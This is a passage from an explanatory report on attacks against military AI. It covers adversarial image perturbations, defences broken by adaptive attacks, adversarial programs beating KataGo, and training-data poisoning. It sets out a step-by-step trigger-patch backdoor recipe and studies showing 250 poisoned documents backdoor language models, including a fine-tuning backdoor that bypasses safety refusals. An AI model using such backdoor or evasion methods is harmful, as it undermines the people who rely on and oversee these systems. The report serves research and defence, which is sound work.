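The same team tested two defences. The first deals with theft. The owner splits the training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each, puts one into service and keeps the rest in reserve. If an enemy steals the model in service, the owner replaces it with another, so the thief must again attack a model whose weights they don't know.

Each model, however, learns from less data. Under an attack by someone with no inside knowledge, a single model trained on all the pictures kept 18% accuracy, while models each trained on a third of the pictures kept only 10% to 12%. The owner loses 6 to 8 points against every outsider to gain 2 to 4 points over the 8% that a thief would leave. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the defence is worth considering only when theft is very likely.

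An owner could avoid this drawback by training every reserve model on all the data. The second row of the table approximates that case, because the attacker held a separately trained network with the same design and training data as the target, much as a thief would after the owner had swapped models. The target's accuracy still fell to 10%. Replacing the weights protected this network far less than replacing a key protects a cipher.

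The second defence scrambles each picture before the network processes it, for instance by shuffling its pixels according to a secret rule. This made attacks much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the model. It also reduced the network's accuracy by about 20% even without an attack, because networks of this type recognise objects from patterns among neighbouring pixels, and shuffling breaks up those patterns. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not reproduce the scrambling, and left open what happens when the attacker finds out about the defence.

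### Attacking without the weights

A black-box attacker can build a substitute model, as in the RAND test, or query the target itself. If the target returns scores, the attacker can use them to guide the search for an input that fools it, as the Tencent team did with the Tesla's wipers. If it returns only labels, the attacker can start with a picture that the model already gets wrong and change it little by little towards the picture they want to use, checking each time that the answer is still wrong. Smith and Ingram (2025), of the US weapons laboratory Sandia, mention a method that needs only labels in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*.

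Queries can find mistakes even in models with strong defences. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared, in pairs, four image models already adversarially trained on ImageNet. A search program adjusted the settings of a picture generator to find pictures to which the two models confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". It used only the models' output scores, not their gradients. Each search tried 22 pictures per round for at most 500 rounds, or about 11,000 queries to each model.

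The team collected 1,008 such pictures and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Whichever label a person chose, one model in the pair had to disagree, so the average agreement between models and people had to be 50%. A model that classified the pictures as people do would still have scored well above 50%, and the others would have scored lower. The four models' scores ranged only from 48.6% to 51.3%. The majority choice of the other participants predicted an individual's choice at least 85% of the time.

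Reznik and colleagues also showed the pictures to 17 other adversarially trained models that had played no part in the search. These models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures therefore misled models they were not designed for, but less often. Because the pictures came from a generator and could look unnatural, the result does not show how easily an attacker could alter a particular photograph.

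In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how well attacks transfer between vision-language models, which answer in text when a user uploads a picture. They used freely available models to compute small changes to pictures, then submitted the altered pictures to commercial models. They reported success rates above 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Success meant that the model described the picture as showing something the attackers had chosen, a stricter standard than in RAND's test, where any wrong label counted. The attackers could upload their files directly, and OpenAI has since released newer models.

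An enemy that hasn't captured a drone can't submit thousands of pictures to it and read off the scores. At best, the enemy can watch what the drone does. Using a substitute model is therefore more realistic than querying the drone, but the enemy gets no feedback until the attack is in use. Smith and Ingram caution that academic attacks often ignore such operational conditions and may fail in the real world. They add that someone who has already broken into the computer often has more practical ways to corrupt an AI system than calculating changes to its inputs.

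### Defences that failed once attackers adapted

RAND's network had no defence, so its attacker had nothing to adapt to. Many researchers have proposed defences that seemed to stop nearly every attack, until someone who knew how the defence worked designed an attack against it.

In defensive distillation, an early case, the developer trains a second network to reproduce the first one's probabilities, in a way that pushes the second network's own probabilities very close to 0 or 1. Its inventors reported in 2015 that this cut the success rate of attacks from about 95% to about 0.5% on handwritten digits. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of Berkeley showed in 2017 that the network was as easy to fool as before. The extreme probabilities had shrunk the gradient to almost nothing, which left existing attacks with no usable direction to follow. Carlini and Wagner instead computed the gradient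 from the scores that the network converts into probabilities, and their attack succeeded every time.

In a second paper that year, Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods of detecting altered pictures. An attacker facing a detector must fool both the detector and the classifier, so the researchers combined these goals into a single objective. They found that attackers could defeat all ten detectors this way.

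Anish Athalye joined them in 2018 for the paper on obfuscated gradients, which found that the flaw in distillation was common. The three looked at nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted, all presented as resistant to attackers with white-box access. Seven relied on hiding the gradient that leads an attacker to the model's errors, but left the errors in place. Some, for example, rounded off pixel values before the model saw them. Rounding turns a smooth slope into flat steps, on which the gradient is zero. The attackers calculated the gradient as if the rounding were not there, and the direction they got was good enough to find the errors. Other defences altered each picture at random, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven completely and the seventh in part. The remaining two defences were forms of adversarial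 training, which does not depend on hiding the gradient.

Researchers then began to test their own defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues circumvented all thirteen published defences they tested, most of which had already undergone some adaptive testing. They concluded that nobody can automate such attacks, because each has to be tuned to its target. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. Their adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences, most of which had originally seemed to stop almost every attack.

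Attackers' knowledge mattered far more in these cases than in RAND's experiment. Attacks on distillation almost always failed when the attacker ignored the defence and almost always succeeded when the attacker understood it. A defence that works by confusing attackers protects best against those who know least about it, so its owner has the most to lose when the design leaks. Still, the 2020 team chose which defences to attack, so its success against all of them doesn't show how often defences fail in general. The attackers in these image studies could also read the model's weights, take as long as they liked and alter pictures digitally.

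Earlier failures have changed what developers check. *Divided We Fall* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2025) describes a defence that combines nine small networks, one trained on ordinary pictures and eight on attacked ones, with a component that decides how much weight each network's answer gets. Meymani and Razavi-Far ran their attacks through the whole system, including that component. They also confirmed that accuracy fell steadily as the attacks grew stronger, which often does not happen when a defence merely hides its gradient. They report accuracy above 90% on ordinary pictures and better resistance than earlier defences of the same type. But they were testing their own defence, as were the inventors of the defences that later failed.

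### Current scores

Public leaderboards now give more reliable results. The best known, RobustBench, tests defended models with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, three of which use the model's weights. The score, called robust accuracy, is the share of pictures that a model labels correctly under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared these scores with the accuracy of the best models without adversarial training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported a higher ImageNet score than any in Bunzel's tally.

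| Test set and largest change to each pixel value | Best ordinary model, no attack | Most robust model, no attack | Most robust model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories), 8 steps out of 255 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories), 8 steps | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories), 4 steps, leaderboard | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet, 4 steps, Wang, Li and colleagues | 91.0% | 83.9% | 71.0% |

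These scores are well above the 46% that Mądry and colleagues' best network kept on CIFAR-10 in 2017. An attacker with the weights cut the accuracy of RAND's undefended network from 73% to 8%, but cut that of the model in the bottom row only from 83.9% to 71.0%, spoiling about one in seven of the answers it would have got right. The two tests used different pictures and attacks, so the comparison is rough. Even so, an attacker with a stolen copy can no longer make the best image models useless with changes this small.

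AutoAttack applies the same four attacks to every model, so an attack tailored to a particular model could lower that model's score but never raise it. The limit on how much an attacker may change the picture matters more. Wang, Li and colleagues trained their model only against small changes to every pixel, then tested it on attacks that can change a few pixels a lot. Accuracy fell to 46.7% when the total change was limited to what it takes to turn about 25 pixels from black to white. Other kinds of change fall outside these limits. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites an experiment in which shifting the hue and saturation of CIFAR-10 pictures, without altering their brightness, brought the accuracy of ordinary networks below 10%.

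Making a model robust to attack tends to lower its accuracy even when no one attacks it. Bunzel compared each of 30 robust ImageNet models with an ordinary model of the same or a closely related architecture and found that the robust ones were on average 8.5 points less accurate on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-100 the average loss was 17.5 points. An army would have to weigh these extra mistakes, such as vehicles missed or misidentified, against attacks that might be rare.

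### Whether larger models have closed the gap

Larger models have narrowed the gap on ImageNet. The smallest of the four models that Reznik and colleagues studied has 44.5 million weights and scored 42.2% under AutoAttack. The two largest have just under 200 million, a little over four times as many, and scored 60.1% and 62.3%, a gain of 18 to 20 points. The model that scored 71.0% has about a billion weights, about five times as many as those two, and gained another 9 to 11 points. The models also differ in their training methods and data, and the billion-weight model learned from about a thousand times as many pictures.

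The amount of computation adversarial training requires has held such work back. Wang, Li and colleagues cite an estimate that it takes 3 to 30 times as much computation as ordinary training. They avoided most of the extra computation by training first on shrunken pictures with one-step attacks, then using full-size pictures and three-step attacks only for a short final stage. In a trial on a smaller model, halving the height and width of the pictures in the first stage cut the computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by only 2 points.

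CIFAR-10 is a simpler test, but the outlook there is worse. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of eight sizes on between 5 million and 100 million artificial pictures. They then fitted a formula for the loss $L$ in terms of the number of weights $N$ and the number of pictures $D$:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

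The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. $E$ is the loss that remains however large they become. Lower-quality pictures raise $E$, and the full formula accounts for this. The team used the results to train a network on 300 million artificial pictures that reached 74%, a record at the time. The best score on the leaderboard is now only about a point higher.

According to the formula, robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record network needed. The team estimated that this would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time 3,000 years. The estimate assumes that training methods don't change, and Bartoldson and colleagues argue that progress will have to come from better methods and designs.

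People may do no better than 90% on the attacked pictures. When the team showed volunteers pictures that had fooled its best network, the volunteers often disagreed with the original label too. The attack had changed about a tenth of the pictures so much that the label no longer fitted, so no model could be expected to classify them correctly. The study was small, but it suggests that the remaining gap on CIFAR-10 is closer to 15 percentage points than to 25.

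It is less clear what to expect from the largest systems now in use, because the leaderboard's newest model dates from 2024 and all the leaderboard's tests involve sorting pictures into fixed categories. For language models, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* cites research in which larger models were more accurate but not consistently harder to attack.

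## Superhuman Go programs beaten by opponents trained against them

A program that plays Go far better than any human is a clearer test than an image model of whether superior ability protects a system from an opponent who has studied it, because image models make mistakes even when nobody attacks them. Wang and colleagues tested KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Enthusiasts and professionals had practised with it since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weaknesses they later found.

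In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo uses a neural network to propose moves and estimate the chance of winning from a given position. A search then follows promising moves several turns ahead and runs the network on the positions it reaches. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Without search, KataGo plays like a weak professional. The researchers estimate that with more than 128 visits it is better than any human. At 512 visits, its estimated rating is more than 600 points above the top human player's, a gap at which the stronger side should win about 98% of games.

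The attacker had gray-box access. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the weights, and the network never changed. During a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

### Training an opponent for a single victim

KataGo learned by playing tens of millions of games against itself. Wang and colleagues trained an attacker program against a frozen copy of KataGo. They trained it only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

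The attacker also searches ahead, but it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies and its own network only for its own moves. A Go program normally predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, which makes sense when it is playing itself. The attacker's predictions leave out KataGo's search, so they underestimate KataGo's strength. Simulating that search as well would have multiplied the computation by the number of visits KataGo used.

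The attacker's network had about a million weights, compared with KataGo's 47 million, and started with random values. Because an untrained network would lose almost every game against a strong opponent and learn slowly, the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo, which the developer had published. They moved it to a stronger version each time it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the strongest network, they gradually increased KataGo's search to as many as 131,072 visits and raised the win rate needed for each step to 75%.

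Training the researchers' first attacker took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass while it was behind on points, which ended the game. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. But in some positions passing is the best move, and there the rule forced KataGo to throw away stones.

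Training against the patched program produced a second attacker with a different method. It places a small group of stones and lets KataGo form a ring around them. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

### Strong against KataGo, weak against everyone else

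The second attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. KataGo lost less often with more search, but the attacker still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at 10 million, a setting at which KataGo takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

Training this attacker took 14% as much computation as training KataGo, the equivalent of about three weeks on a hundred graphics chips. A version trained for roughly half as long won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. Two perfect players who took each colour equally often would each win half their games, so a win rate of 97% against KataGo means its exploitability is at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50.

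Yet the attacker is bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and after a month of public play online and more than 2,300 games, it had a beginner's rank. It loses to novices but beats KataGo, which beats professionals. The attacker won because it had been trained to beat one opponent, and it was nearly useless against others. This is the clearest support so far for Knight's suggestion that mastering an enemy's weaknesses can matter more than having the better weapon.

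An attacker trained to beat one Go program was much less effective against others. Without further training, it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Even those wins are notable, since the best human players almost never beat such programs.

The method transferred much better when a person used it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won 14 out of 15 against the top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, a custom version that someone else ran. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the ring to beat several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt, whose code is not public.

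Finding the weakness required a copy of the network and about a million games, but an expert could learn how to exploit it from game records. Keeping FineArt's code private did not protect it, because an openly available program had the same weakness.

The researchers also tested whether KataGo could avoid losing moves by searching for longer. In ten positions where it had made the losing move at 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000 visits. In five positions from games it had lost while using a million visits, it still chose a losing move every time, even after a billion visits.

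### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which an opponent was building the trap. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

After a year of this training, KataGo no longer lost to the original attacker. The researchers then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, using 8% of the computation that had gone into the defence, and the attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92%. It won with a slight variation on the ring.

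They also found a new attack in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but did much worse beyond about 1,000 visits.

Wu added positions from both attackers to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the newer ring attack won only 3% of games at 4,096 visits, down from 65%, and the stone-giving trick no longer worked at all at 512 visits. The researchers trained another attacker, which used a larger, longer ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. They built it from an earlier attacker, and the additional training took less than 1% of the computation KataGo had used in total.

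For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained on a mix of games, 82% of them ordinary games against itself and the rest against the latest attacker. The attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. With at least 16 visits, each new KataGo usually beat the attacker it had just trained against and all earlier ones. But the attacker from the final round, which KataGo never trained against, won 90% of games. The total training used to produce that attacker was 26% of the defender's.

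The third defence used a different type of network. Most strong Go programs use convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail on large rings. The researchers therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With 65,536 visits, it was about as good as the best humans and won two of three games against professionals. It lost 78% of games to an adapted ring attack.

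The transformer result also counts against the idea that a program becomes safer as it gets better. As the transformer program grew stronger during training, it became more vulnerable to the original attacker, which had never played against it. Beating it still took a lot of computation, however. Adapting the attacker took about 70% as much as training the program, or more than four times as much if the attacker's earlier training is included.

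The 92% and 90% win rates come from games played with less search than the games in the table below. The last column counts all of an attacker's training, including what it inherited from earlier attackers.

| Program attacked | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins with more search | Attacker's computation as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 97% | 72% (10 million visits) | 10% |
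| KataGo in December 2023 | 65% | 27% (65,536 visits) | 13% |
| KataGo in May 2024 | 75% | 56% (65,536 visits) | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% (65,536 visits) | 26% |

(The share in the first row is below 14% because Tseng and colleagues put the cost of KataGo's training higher than Wang and colleagues did.)

So the defences did help. The undefended KataGo still lost most of its games at 10 million visits, while two of the three defended versions won most of theirs with less than a hundredth of that search. The version with nine rounds of training also held up well at high search settings against two new attackers that the researchers trained against it. They won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. That doesn't prove the version is safe from new attackers at high settings, because the original attacker made little progress for hundreds of chip-days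 before it suddenly found a strategy that worked.

The nine rounds made KataGo slightly weaker in ordinary play. The undefended 2022 version beat the defended one in 66% of games at 4,096 visits, though the defended version remained clearly superhuman.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours the attacker, but their figures for computation are more mixed. Over the nine rounds, they spent 18 times as much computation on training attackers as on training KataGo to resist them. Learning to beat a known attack takes little computation. The attacker's advantage came from training last, against a program that could no longer change.

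### Why poker programs might do better

The transformer's failure led Tseng and colleagues to suspect that the weakness came from self-play, the training method all these programs share. Playing only against copies of itself does little to prepare a program for unfamiliar opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that learns to beat its current self will move from rock to paper to scissors and back, and an opponent who knows which move it stopped on can beat it every time.

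The best-known poker programs use a different method, counterfactual regret minimization. The program plays many practice hands against itself. After each hand, it calculates how much better or worse each alternative would have done at each decision, and adds the difference to that alternative's running total, called its regret. It then picks each alternative with a probability proportional to its regret, ignoring negative totals. When practice ends, it plays the average of all its practice strategies rather than the last one. In rock-paper-scissors, that average approaches one third for each move, which no opponent can exploit.

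In a two-player game with directly opposed interests, if neither side's average regret is more than $\varepsilon$, then

$$\text{exploitability} \leq 2\varepsilon$$

and $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero as practice goes on. As in the depot game, an opponent who obtained the finished strategy would know only the odds: how often the program bluffs with each hand, but not which cards it holds.

This guarantee applies only to the game the program practised, and only after enough practice. Wang and colleagues note that the method, which has beaten professional players, has difficulty with very large games. Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly for some small games, but for some larger versions of poker they have only lower bounds, which can show that a strategy is weak but not that it is strong. A related method has found approximately unexploitable play for Stratego, a board game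 of hidden armies with a game tree $10^{175}$ times larger than that of Go. Both Go teams list these methods as promising defences, but neither tested its attack on a poker or Stratego program. The Go results therefore show what can happen to programs trained for strength, and may not apply to programs trained to be unexploitable.

Attackers of this type have also succeeded outside Go. Adam Gleave and colleagues had earlier beaten simulated humanoids in a physical contest, though these were below human level. In Go, another group, working at the same time as Wang and colleagues, trained an opponent that won 65% of games against a copy of AlphaZero at 800 visits. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster way of finding weaknesses, called MADRID. It searches directly for varied game situations in which a given program does badly, without training an opponent, and it does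 not depend on how the program is built.

### From a board game to war

The attackers in Go had several advantages that an army would rarely have. They could lose hundreds of thousands of games and pay only for electricity. An army testing a trick on real enemy drones would lose equipment or people with each failure, and would reveal what it was attempting. Even a well-informed person may need many attempts. In Pelrine's later games, one of the newer ring attacks took more than 20 tries against KataGo at 512 visits, although the one with the larger ring worked on the third try at 4,096 visits.

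The attackers also practised in a perfect copy of the real contest, because the rules of Go are fixed and both players see the whole board. An army with a captured drone could run its software, but it would also have to simulate weather, terrain, other drones and the people giving orders. An attack that worked there might exploit an error in the simulation instead of a weakness in the drone.

The attacks were also trained against a victim program that did not change. Wu's update in early 2024 made two attacks almost worthless within a few months, and an enemy force might blunt an attack in the same way if it could retrain and replace its models. But Wu knew exactly what to train against because the researchers had told him which positions to use, which an attacker would not tell its enemy.

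In other respects war would favour the attacker more than Go does. KataGo always receives an accurate picture of the board, whereas an enemy can interfere with what a drone's camera sees. A Go player has at most a few hundred legal moves, while a soldier has far more ways to act. KataGo was also superhuman by a wide margin, which few military systems are likely to be. Tseng and colleagues argue for these reasons that if robustness can't be achieved in Go, it will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended settings. Their argument gives good reason to think that military systems have exploitable weaknesses, but less reason to think that an enemy would find them in time, because finding weaknesses in Go programs depended on a perfect simulator and the ability to retry without penalty.

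Human supervision also matters. An amateur who took over from KataGo at the right moment could defeat the ring almost every time by capturing the stones inside it before the opponent captured the ring. But KataGo's estimate would have given no reason to step in, since it still showed a near-certain win. The supervisor of a similar military system would have to spot the trap without the system's help, and quickly enough to act.

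## Experiments in turning a model to an adversary's purposes

The attackers in Go could make KataGo lose but could not make it do anything else for them. Turning a military system against its owners usually requires a more specific failure, such as a drone labelling a friendly truck as an enemy tank.

Making an image model give a particular wrong label can be much harder than making it give any wrong label. The model outputs the label with the highest score. Suppose it scores a picture of a friendly truck at 5 for "friendly truck", 4 for "bus" and 1 for "enemy tank", and each step of tampering closes the gap between the right label and a rival by 0.5. An attacker who only wants the truck misidentified needs just over two steps for "bus" to overtake "friendly truck", while an attacker who wants the model to output "enemy tank" needs just over eight.

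If a simple model scores each label $j$ with a weighted sum $w_j \cdot x$, lifting a label $t$ above the right label $y$ means changing every pixel by just over

$$\epsilon_t = \frac{(w_y - w_t) \cdot x}{\sum_i |w_{y,i} - w_{t,i}|}$$

An attacker who will accept any error can pick the label that requires the smallest change, $\epsilon_t$, but one who needs a particular label must make the change that label requires, or a larger one if a third label would otherwise score higher.

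An attacker who can alter the picture digitally can still choose which error the model makes, as the attacks on OpenAI's vision-language models showed. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that computed patches can succeed more than half the time even on object detectors that nobody has tampered with. It is the final report of TrojAI, a programme on hidden backdoors run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services.

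Applying the change to the right object may be harder than calculating it. An army can paint its own tanks to hide them from an enemy drone. But to make the drone mistake one of the enemy's own trucks for a tank, the army would have to mark the truck or place something next to it. It could avoid this by tampering with the model before the war so that a prearranged sign changes its answers.

### Training a detector on a false rule

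In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested this kind of tampering on military vehicle detection. Their targets were object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. Few military picture collections are public, so they built their own from online sources, with 1,456 pictures showing 2,438 civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks.

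They used a modified version of an existing attack called BadDet, which works as follows.

1. The attacker picks a trigger and a target label. Here the trigger was a colourful square between 10 and 50 pixels wide, and the target label was "military truck".
2. The attacker pastes the trigger into some of the training pictures. Liezenga and colleagues put it in the top left corner and made it slightly transparent.
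3. The attacker changes the labels in those pictures to "military truck", even where the picture shows a civilian car.
4. The owner trains a detector on the whole collection without noticing.
5. The attacker shows the trigger to the finished detector.

With $t$ as the target label, the owner is in effect choosing the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_{\text{clean}} L(f_w(x), y) \; + \; \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L(f_w(x_{\text{patch}}), t)$$

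where $x_{\text{patch}}$ is a picture with the trigger pasted in. Clean pictures never contain the trigger, so a model can in principle make both sums small. It labels vehicles by their appearance when the trigger is absent and answers "military truck" when it is present. The attack would also remove the need to reach a particular vehicle, because a patch on a nearby building should change the label of everything in view.

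The detectors in the experiment did not learn the rule this neatly. Liezenga and colleagues retrained two versions of YOLO, a widely used detector, on sets of pictures with different shares poisoned. The table gives the range of results across patch sizes. The F1 score combines the share of objects the detector finds with the share of its labels that are right, and a perfect score is 100.

| Share of pictures poisoned | F1 score on clean pictures | Success of the attack |
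|---|---|---|
| None | 94 to 95 | Not applicable |
| 20% (newer YOLO only) | 88 to 92 | 5% to 10% |
| 30% | 77 to 86 | 17% to 39% |
| 40% | 62 to 77 | 35% to 52% |

The attack worked about half the time at best, and by then the detector did so badly on ordinary pictures that its owner would probably have noticed. BadDet had reported success rates of 48.5% and 75.7% on two standard collections of everyday photographs, with 30% of the pictures poisoned.

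The modest success rates may overstate what the patch did. The detectors often labelled clean pictures "military truck" at least as frequently as pictures with the patch. Liezenga and colleagues suspect that the false labels had taught the detectors to confuse the vehicles. In that case the attacker damaged the model without gaining control over when it fails. The patch size also had no consistent effect, so an attacker would have to find a good size by trial and error, which an outsider is unlikely to have the chance to do.

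### Screening the pictures

The team's own tool, AutoDetect, checks pictures for patches before anyone trains on them. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and then rebuilds the picture from it. After training on everyday photographs, the network rebuilds ordinary scenes well and unusual patterns badly. AutoDetect compares each picture with its rebuilt version, averages the error within every window of 25 by 25 pixels, and flags the picture if its highest average is far above the normal level for clean pictures. The researchers needed only 99 clean vehicle pictures to establish that level.

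AutoDetect had an AUROC of 0.94 on the vehicle collection and about 0.97 on the two collections of everyday photographs. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned picture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. But AutoDetect can only narrow the search for poisoned pictures. If a tool wrongly flagged 5% of clean pictures, a collection of 100,000 would produce about 5,000 false alarms to check by hand, though that is still far less work than checking every picture.

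AutoDetect barely detected patches 10 or 15 pixels wide in pictures 320 pixels wide. A 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate, 39%, in Liezenga and colleagues' tests at 30% poisoning, although they question whether such small patches can affect a model enough to matter.

Both the attack and the screening used pictures taken mostly from the ground, with patches added by computer. A real patch on a wall would appear at different sizes and angles, and rarely in the top left corner of the picture. The researchers call for larger and more realistic collections of military images before anyone draws firm conclusions.

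### Poisoning without breaking in

An adversary may not need access to the training files to corrupt a model if the owner trains it on photographs of the adversary's equipment. Three researchers at the US Army Cyber Institute describe how this could work in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. An adversary knows that the United States wants pictures of the adversary's armoured vehicles to train a targeting model. In peacetime, it paints a red star on every vehicle it expects to be under surveillance, and the model learns that enemy vehicles have red stars. When war comes, the adversary removes the stars to hide its vehicles and paints stars on civilian ones so that the model identifies civilians as combatants.

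The starred vehicles in this plan really are enemy vehicles, so their labels are correct and checking the labels would not expose the plan. But the plan is hypothetical, and a model would probably learn the shape of the hull and turret as well as the star, so it might still recognise the tank without the star.

Researchers have used both ideas in this plan in laboratory attacks. Reese and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers poisoned image models with training pictures that did not look suspicious individually. In other experiments, the attackers used something already in the pictures, such as a red car, as the trigger and changed only the labels.

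Liezenga and colleagues point out that military developers increasingly rely on public image collections and ready-made models, because building everything themselves would be very slow or impossible. Someone who can edit a ready-made model doesn't need to poison any data. According to Reese and colleagues, attackers can write a backdoor directly into the weights, or hide one in the architecture by altering a standard component.

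### A backdoor from 250 documents

Language models are more exposed to poisoning because developers train them on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much poisoned text an attacker would need. Researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and universities collaborated on the study.

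The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Larger models normally learn from more text, so each model got about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned from these documents would respond to the trigger with gibberish.

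The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 such documents through the training text. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half or twice the usual amount of clean text, and they trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. They measured success by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and a rise of 50 means the text has visibly deteriorated.

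The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of all four sizes, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison because they train on the most text. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could make up for the extra clean text. That can't be the whole explanation, because changing the amount of clean text also made little difference when model size stayed the same. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so perhaps adding more of it does little to weaken what the model has learned about the trigger.

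This result conflicts less with the vehicle experiment than the percentages suggest. Poisoning 20% of the vehicle collection means altering fewer than 300 pictures, which is close to the number of documents that worked here. If the number of poisoned examples matters, rather than their share, the high percentages may partly reflect the collection's small size. Neither study tested whether the same rule holds for object detectors.

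The main limit of the result is that the attack only makes the model produce gibberish. An enemy who printed the trigger on its documents might make a poisoned model useless for summarising them, but this would not turn the model to the enemy's purposes. In its account of the study, Anthropic describes the behaviour as low-stakes and leaves open whether so few poisoned documents would be enough for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as bypassing safety rules or putting security flaws into code.

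Souly and colleagues came closer to something an attacker could use when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which developers teach a model how to behave. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a freely available model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests, and it did about as well as before on standard tests. To use such a backdoor, an attacker would have to get examples into the fine-tuning data, which developers often collect from contractors, and later be able to send the model a request.

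The attacker in these experiments needed to know very little about the model, because the poisoned documents did not depend on its weights or architecture and the same method worked at every model size tested. The attacker did need to get the documents into the training data. Anthropic considers this the main obstacle, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could add more poisoned text by making the page longer.

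Poisoning a model trained on public text may not be very hard. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison 0.27% of a typical training set, around 1,700 times the share that was enough to poison their largest model. It would be much harder to poison a model that an army trained only on its own files.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

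Owners usually train a model further before they use it. An army might fine-tune a public model on its own pictures or reports, hoping to erase anything hidden in the model.

Backdoors in image models have often survived when the models were adapted for new uses. Reese and colleagues describe early experiments in which a visual trigger made a classifier mislabel a stop sign, and the backdoor remained after researchers retrained the model for a new task. In later work, attackers corrupted a general-purpose image model, and the backdoor carried over to several systems built on it.

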